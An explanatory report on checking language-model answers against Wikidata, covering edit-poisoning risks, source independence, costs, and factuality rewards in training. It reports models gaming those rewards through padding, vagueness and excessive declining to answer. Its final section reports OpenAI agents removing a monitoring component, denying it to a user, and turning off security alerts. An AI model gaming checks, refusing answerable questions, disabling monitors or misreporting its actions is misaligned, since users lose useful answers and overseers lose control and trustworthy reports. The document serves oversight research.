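| 7 days | 10 | 70 | 80 | 7 | 17 |
| 30 days | 0 | 300 | 300 | 30 | 30 |

With these numbers, a one-week wait works best for birthplaces, but any wait makes the data on mayors worse. A team should therefore set the period separately for each property. The totals weight falsified and outdated values equally, which understates the harm where someone stands to gain from the falsehood. No practical waiting period would keep out false edits that go uncorrected for months.

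### Sources and second databases

A checker can require an independent source for every statement it relies on. This would rule out the founder's item, which cites only his company's website. But if 72 percent of statements have a source and 67 percent of sources are authoritative, as the earlier studies suggest, only about half of Wikidata's statements would qualify. The rule would also exclude more statements about subjects that Wikidata already covers poorly. An editor can also get around the rule by citing a respectable page that doesn't contain the fact.

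A checker can also require a matching value in a second database. This is strong protection if the databases are independent, because an attacker would have to change both. Suppose each has a wrong value for 2 percent of facts. If their errors are independent, both have wrong values for only 4 facts in 10,000. If the second database copies half its values from the first, that number rises to 102, and if it copies everything, to 200, the same as for a single database.

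Well-known databases such as DBpedia, YAGO and Wikidata often share data. Google used Freebase to start its Knowledge Graph, and Wikidata later received Freebase data too, so if Google and Wikidata agree, both values may come from the same old Freebase entry. Data can also be copied in both directions between Wikipedia and Wikidata. A bot may import a false date from Wikipedia into Wikidata, and a Wikipedia infobox in another language may then display it. Each copy seems to confirm the others, and if an editor corrects one, a later import can restore the error.

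A team should therefore trace where each database got the value being checked. A hospital register and a national library's catalog may be independent sources for a birth date, but not if the library took the date from Wikidata. Few facts will have two independent records, so the team should require two only for claims where a wrong verdict would do real harm.

### Alerts and high-stakes verdicts

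A checker can use Wikidata's edit history to detect recent changes to the statements it relies on. Almost all changes are harmless, so to save reviewers' time, the checker should compare its verdicts before and after a change and alert a person only if they differ. These alerts require few resources, but they don't catch a false statement that was there before the checker first looked.

For claims about elections, medicine or crimes by living people, a team can adopt a stricter rule that no single edit can reverse a verdict. If an edit would change "supported" to "contradicted" or the reverse, the checker withholds the new verdict until a person has confirmed the change in an outside source. Requiring a second edit from a different account would be much weaker, since one person may control several accounts, as was probably the case with the group that targeted Shah's page.

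Under this rule, when a politician really dies or a court overturns a conviction, the old verdict is wrong until someone reviews the change. If the checker returns "undecided" in the meantime, an attacker can still suppress the verdict, though not reverse it, and can keep reviewers busy by making many edits. The best compromise is probably to show the old verdict with a notice that the underlying statement has changed, and to review the most widely used claims first.

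### Open and closed references

A team could avoid most of these problems by using a reference that only its owner's staff can edit. Strangers couldn't change the anthem listed for a country, and publicists would have to persuade an employee to make the edits they want. This is a real advantage for a narrow subject such as drug names.

The owner of a knowledge base can change anything in it, including facts about itself, and outsiders may have no way to notice. If a chatbot's developer also owns the knowledge base used to check it, the developer could improve the chatbot's score by editing the knowledge base instead of fixing the chatbot. An owner can also shut down the knowledge base entirely, as Google did with Freebase.

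Some power over Wikidata is centralized too. In 2019 only about 60 administrators could write the rules of its abuse filter. But its edit history is public, so Trokhymovych and colleagues could identify the exact edit behind Siri's mistake about Bulgaria. Mantzarlis could likewise count a group's edits on Wikipedia and date their removal. If an employee had made similar changes in a private database, an outsider would have seen only the altered answers.

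A reference can restrict who edits it and still let outsiders see its past versions. UMLS, the US medical reference, restricts editing but publishes dated releases. Registered users can keep old copies and look for changes, though the releases don't show who made a change or why. For high-stakes claims, this combination is safer than a database anyone can edit or one whose history only the owner can see. Most other subjects have no such reference, and for those, Wikidata with a waiting period and alerts is a better choice than a private database that outsiders can't inspect.

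## Running the checks at scale as a form of oversight

A developer can use knowledge-base checks to benchmark a model before release, filter each answer, monitor a sample of users' conversations, or provide a reward during training. The lookup is the same in all four uses, but its mistakes do different kinds of damage in each.

### What a wrong verdict costs

| Use | Cost of rejecting a true claim | Cost of accepting a false claim | When a person should decide |
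|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The score is slightly too low | The score is slightly too high | Before release, on every "contradicted" verdict |
| Filter | A user loses a correct answer | A user trusts a falsehood more | Before the filter blocks claims about medicine, crime or elections |
| Monitor | The error rate looks too high | The error rate looks too low | Regularly, on a random sample of each verdict |
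| Reward | The model learns to avoid a true statement | The model learns to repeat a falsehood | On the rules before training, and on sampled answers during it |

Errors in the checks matter least when the checks are used for a benchmark. A few thousand claims might produce a few hundred contradictions, and people can read all of them before anyone publishes a score.

A filter has to act within seconds. If a model is wrong only 5 percent of the time, about three-quarters of the claims rejected by a checker like Wilberg's would be correct, so a filter should rarely delete a claim. It can instead show the stored value and its source beside the claim. Withholding whole answers, as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-4o's low-scoring medical answers, makes sense only where giving no answer is safer than giving a wrong one.

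A monitor doesn't change what users see, and a team can correct its error rate by having people review a few hundred verdicts. The sample should include undecided claims, because they contained most of the missed falsehoods in the earlier calculation with 1,000 claims.

Mistakes are hardest to undo in training, because a model can retain a wrong value after editors have corrected it.

### The load from a million answers a day

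Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day with ten claims each, and the checker sends two queries per claim, one to find the item and one to fetch its statements. The average load is

1,000,000 × 10 × 2 / 86,400 ≈ 231 queries per second

and the busiest hour might bring twice that. Wikimedia Enterprise's free allowance of 50,000 direct requests a month would last less than four minutes. The public query service is already under strain, so a responsible developer would not send it this load.

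| Arrangement | Queries per second to the public service | Answers to split into claims per day |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything live | 231 | 1,000,000 |
| Add a cache that answers 80 percent of queries | 46 | 1,000,000 |
| Check 1 percent of answers, without a cache | 2.3 | 10,000 |
| Check everything on a local copy | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A cache stores recent results, so a thousand claims about Marie Curie's birthplace need only one lookup. The 80 percent figure is invented, and the real one depends on how often users ask about the same subjects. If the checker uses live data, it must discard a stored result whenever an editor changes the item, while a result from a snapshot stays valid until the team moves to a newer snapshot.

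Sampling is enough to measure common errors. If 10 percent of answers contain a contradicted claim, a random sample of 10,000 answers estimates that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But a falsehood that appears in only 20 of the day's million answers has an 18 percent chance of being in the sample. A team that worries about rare but harmful errors should therefore check a larger share of the answers about medicine or elections.

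A local copy removes the limits on outside requests and keeps users' questions off other organizations' servers. Both the copy and the audit records take up disk space. At two kilobytes per claim, the records would add 20 gigabytes a day.

### Why extraction can cost more than the lookup

Caching and local copies make lookups cheaper, but a language model still has to read every answer and write out its claims. Suppose an answer has 400 tokens (the word pieces that models process), the instructions have another 400, and the ten claims take 200. For a million answers a day, the model reads 800 million tokens and writes 200 million. At invented prices of $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, that costs $800 a day, while a rented server for the lookups might cost $100.

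Having a model judge each claim adds $2,900 a day to the bill if it reads 500 tokens and writes 20 for each of the ten million claims. Using fixed comparison rules instead avoids most of that expense. With a much cheaper model, extraction might cost no more than the lookups.

Published figures suggest that a less economical design would cost far more. At the 3 to 5 cents per answer that Wilberg reported, checking a million answers a day would cost $30,000 to $50,000 a day. Wikidata's queries are free, so the money must have gone to models and web searches. Searching for text also adds work. Shami and colleagues describe checks against outside text as slow and dependent on the source, and checks inside a knowledge graph as fast and consistent.

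*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the computing needed. The researchers, at Meta, used VeriScore both to extract claims and to check them against the web, which took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running many steps at once, but the models that extracted and judged the claims needed 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training used another 40, so checking took up 44 percent of the chips.

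At a million answers a day, about 12 arrive each second. A checker that takes five seconds per answer would have 58 answers in progress at any moment, compared with almost 1,400 if it took two minutes.

Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that human checking costs about $4 per long answer. At a million answers a day, checking every answer would cost $4 million a day, while checking a daily sample of 500 would cost $2,000. In their training, the model wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, and checking all 16,000 by hand would have cost roughly $64,000. For a large company, the delay would be a bigger obstacle than the price, because each step of training has to wait for the scores.

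### Using the check as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, scored the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer:

reward = format + correctness + factuality

The format term is 1 if the output has the required layout and −1 if not. The correctness term is 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The factuality term is the share of atomic claims in the reasoning that GPT-4o mini judges to be supported by passages from an external knowledge base. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a similar reward that scores each sentence of the reasoning against evidence from a source such as Wikipedia.

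Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| After training | 5 | 173 | 122 |

The model gave 61 fewer wrong answers, which is a benefit, but it got no more questions right. The knowledge base also seems to have contributed little. With the format reward alone, 74 percent of answers were wrong. Adding the factuality term raised that to 81 percent, while adding the correctness term instead lowered it to 61 percent. Using all three terms lowered it to 58 percent, only nine fewer wrong answers than with format and correctness alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding the model for declining to answer.

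The reward can favor declining even when the model is probably right. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average and declining earns 1, so declining is better whenever p is below two-thirds.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that the model Ren and colleagues released declined to answer 93 percent of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10 percent before training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent because accuracy is calculated only on the questions a model answers.

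Developers can choose a less cautious reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value r for "I don't know". Answering then earns more on average when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which is 50 percent if r is 0 and 25 percent if r is −0.5. The method had limits on open-ended questions, which the researchers attribute to too little exploration during training.

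In the broadest recent study, reported in October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including those of Ren and Chen. They could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter model, none gave a substantial improvement over the untrained version. The training runs were small, however, and the run for Chen and colleagues' method used about a tenth of the original steps. The result is a reason to distrust the published gains, but it doesn't show that full-scale training would fail.

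Results are better for short questions with one right answer. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models only for whether the answer was correct and removed test questions about any fact used in training. Accuracy rose on average by about 27 percent relative to the starting level. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 30 to 46 percent on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Accuracy on SimpleQA did not improve meaningfully.

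The training mostly brought out facts the models already held. Yang and colleagues found that a model without this training, given 256 tries, could usually produce the answers that the trained model gave on its first try. This kind of reward can therefore make a model's knowledge easier to access, but the model will still lack facts it never learned.

Yang and colleagues also found little sign that the models were exploiting the judge. The judge was an open-weight language model that they ran themselves because the project needed tens of millions of checks. On a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with people 89 percent of the time before training and 95 percent after, and it never accepted an answer that people had rejected.

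A knowledge base can supply questions for this kind of training. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) builds a graph from text, hides part of a fact and has the model fill in the blank. It also rewards the model's reasoning, but makes that reward depend on the final answer so that plausible reasoning can't make up for a wrong result.

Developers can also train models on triples directly. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trained models to prefer the true value of each triple over wrong values to which they assigned high probability. On a test based on Wikidata, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 21 to 46 percent. Ordinary further training raised it to 37 percent, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't require the new method. Such a gain is evidence of broader factual reliability only if the test facts were not in the training data.

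### How a model can game the reward

A model games a reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. With factuality rewards, the easiest ways are to say less, to say something vague or to keep to what the reference contains. One part of Chen and colleagues' reward is

S / (T + 1)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the checker supports. If a checker used Wikidata for S, three answers about Marie Curie might score as follows:

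| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three relevant facts from Wikidata | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a true fact that Wikidata lacks | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus an irrelevant fact from Wikidata | 4 | 4 | 0.80 |

The model loses reward for the useful fact and gains reward for the padding. Leaving undecided claims out of T would remove the penalty for the useful fact, but then the model could also invent details outside Wikidata's coverage without penalty.

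Vague claims are also safer. If a model assigns a 60 percent probability to someone being born in Warsaw and a 95 percent probability to their being born in Poland, it scores higher on average by writing "Poland".

The narrowing could be severe with an encyclopedia as the reference. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies, Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, so a reward based on Wikipedia would treat the rest as false. Web search makes similar mistakes on a smaller scale. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 claims, and among those on which they agreed, VeriScore correctly judged 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected.

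Models do find these shortcuts. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model reduced its errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was and got an answer that was nearly useless, though almost every claim in it was true. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

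Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a reward for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's answers. The table gives averages over six tests. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as a separate judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's answer.

| What the reward measured | Supported claims | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | — |
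| Accuracy | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 54.4% |

The version with the most accurate claims also gave the least helpful answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it.

Even with the relevance term, the reward can favor padding. In an earlier run without that term, Amatya and colleagues' model answered a question about a garden designer named Diego Suarez with a disclaimer that it had no information about him and a description of what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality. Restoring the term made little difference in their short training runs. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36 percent of the biographies from the model trained with the full reward. The reward probably didn't cause most of this padding, since the other methods that produced long answers had rates up to 46 percent,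 but it didn't discourage it either.

Another remedy is to reward an answer for how many claims it makes relative to the original model's answer. In *Enhancing Reliability*, this restored some of the lost detail, but having a language model compare the two answers did not.

A team that uses Wikidata as a reward should also track coverage during training. A sharp rise suggests that the model is limiting its claims to what Wikidata contains, and a sharp fall suggests that it is moving to claims nobody can check. People should read samples of the highest-scoring answers too, because new ways of gaming the reward are most likely to appear there.

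### High scores from memorized facts

A model can do well when checked against Wikidata because it has memorized Wikidata. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models from scratch only on triples from Google's Knowledge Graph, so they knew which facts were in each model's training data. The largest model with the longest training still got about 5 percent of those facts wrong. On facts left out of the training data, no model had an error rate below 50 percent.

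Because of this gap, testing a model on facts from its training data can make it look ten times as reliable as it is on other facts. Commercial models learn from far more text, so their gap is probably smaller. Checking against Wikidata also misses any errors that the model memorized from Wikidata.

To measure the gap, a developer can keep some facts out of both the training reward and any Wikidata data used in training. The developer should hold out whole subjects rather than single statements, as Hron and colleagues did, because a model could infer a person's age from a date of birth in its training data. The developer also has to look for the held-out facts in other forms. Yang and colleagues searched for test questions similar in meaning to training questions and used a language model to check whether they concerned the same fact. Even so, a developer can seldom remove a well-known fact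 from all the web pages in a model's training data.

Wikidata's edit history can also be used to find statements that editors added after the model's training data ended, and the model can be tested on these. A model without web access can't know about a recent event, such as last month's election, and should decline to answer. It may have learned an older fact, such as the birthplace of a nineteenth-century chemist, from another source, so getting such facts right is better evidence of knowledge beyond Wikidata.

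For example, a model might get 90 percent of 400 statements that editors added long ago right, but only 75 percent of 400 old facts that they added recently. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about five points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A likely explanation is that the recent additions are about more obscure people, because editors usually record famous people's birthplaces first. The team should therefore compare subjects of similar prominence, for instance those with articles in the same number of Wikipedia's language editions. People also need to confirm the new statements in an outside source, since editors have had less time to correct them.

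### Checking models more capable than the checker

The best reason to use knowledge bases for oversight as models improve is that a lookup doesn't require the checker to be more capable than the model. A strong model may persuade a weak judge that Marie Curie was born in Paris, but its argument won't change the birthplace stored in Wikidata.

Hron and colleagues' results offer some support. They trained detectors to recognize a model's errors and found that larger models' errors were harder to detect. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because their measure tends to fall when errors are rarer. Their largest model also had only 1.6 billion parameters. But the knowledge graph they used to label the errors worked the same way regardless of model size.

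The steps before the lookup are less secure. A language model still extracts the claims, and a more capable model could word a falsehood so that the extractor overlooks it. A team can test for this by having people plant false claims in complicated answers and counting how many the extractor sends to the database. But the team can't be sure that its test cases are as subtle as the answers of a model that has learned to avoid detection.

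The benefit also shrinks as models get better at recalling recorded facts. They make fewer errors that a lookup can find, and errors in the knowledge base cause a growing share of the contradictions between it and the model. People will also increasingly use models for work whose results are not in any database.

When a model proposes a new drug or proves a new theorem, Wikidata has no statement about it yet. Scientists can test the drug in experiments, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof. A knowledge base can at most confirm background facts, such as the name of the protein the drug is meant to block.

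Checking facts against a knowledge base doesn't establish that the reasoning connecting them is valid. A model might write, "Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911, so her work was not recognized between those years." Wikidata supports both dates, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because she could have received other awards in between. Rewards based on checking the individual facts in a model's reasoning, such as KnowRL's, have the same limitation.

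Looking up facts in a public knowledge base does not help check what a model says about its own actions. In October 2026, OpenAI found that one of its AI agents had removed a monitoring component from a program the agent was moving to a new system. The agent then told its user that it had not removed the component, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

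The agent's denial was a short, clear claim, and it was false. A checker could extract it correctly and still find no Wikidata item for the program and no property for removing a monitor. It would then be unable to decide the claim, which matters far more for safety than a false claim about someone's birthplace. Someone would have to compare the program's code before and after the agent's work to check it.

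A company could apply the same method to a private record of its agents' actions. Each entry would give the agent, action, file and time, and a checker could compare the agent's account with the entries. If the record is complete, an action with no entry didn't happen, so the checker wouldn't need the open-world assumption. But the agent must not be able to tamper with the record. In another incident that month, an OpenAI agent turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. If an agent can also stop the logging, the record may omit the actions the company most needs to check.
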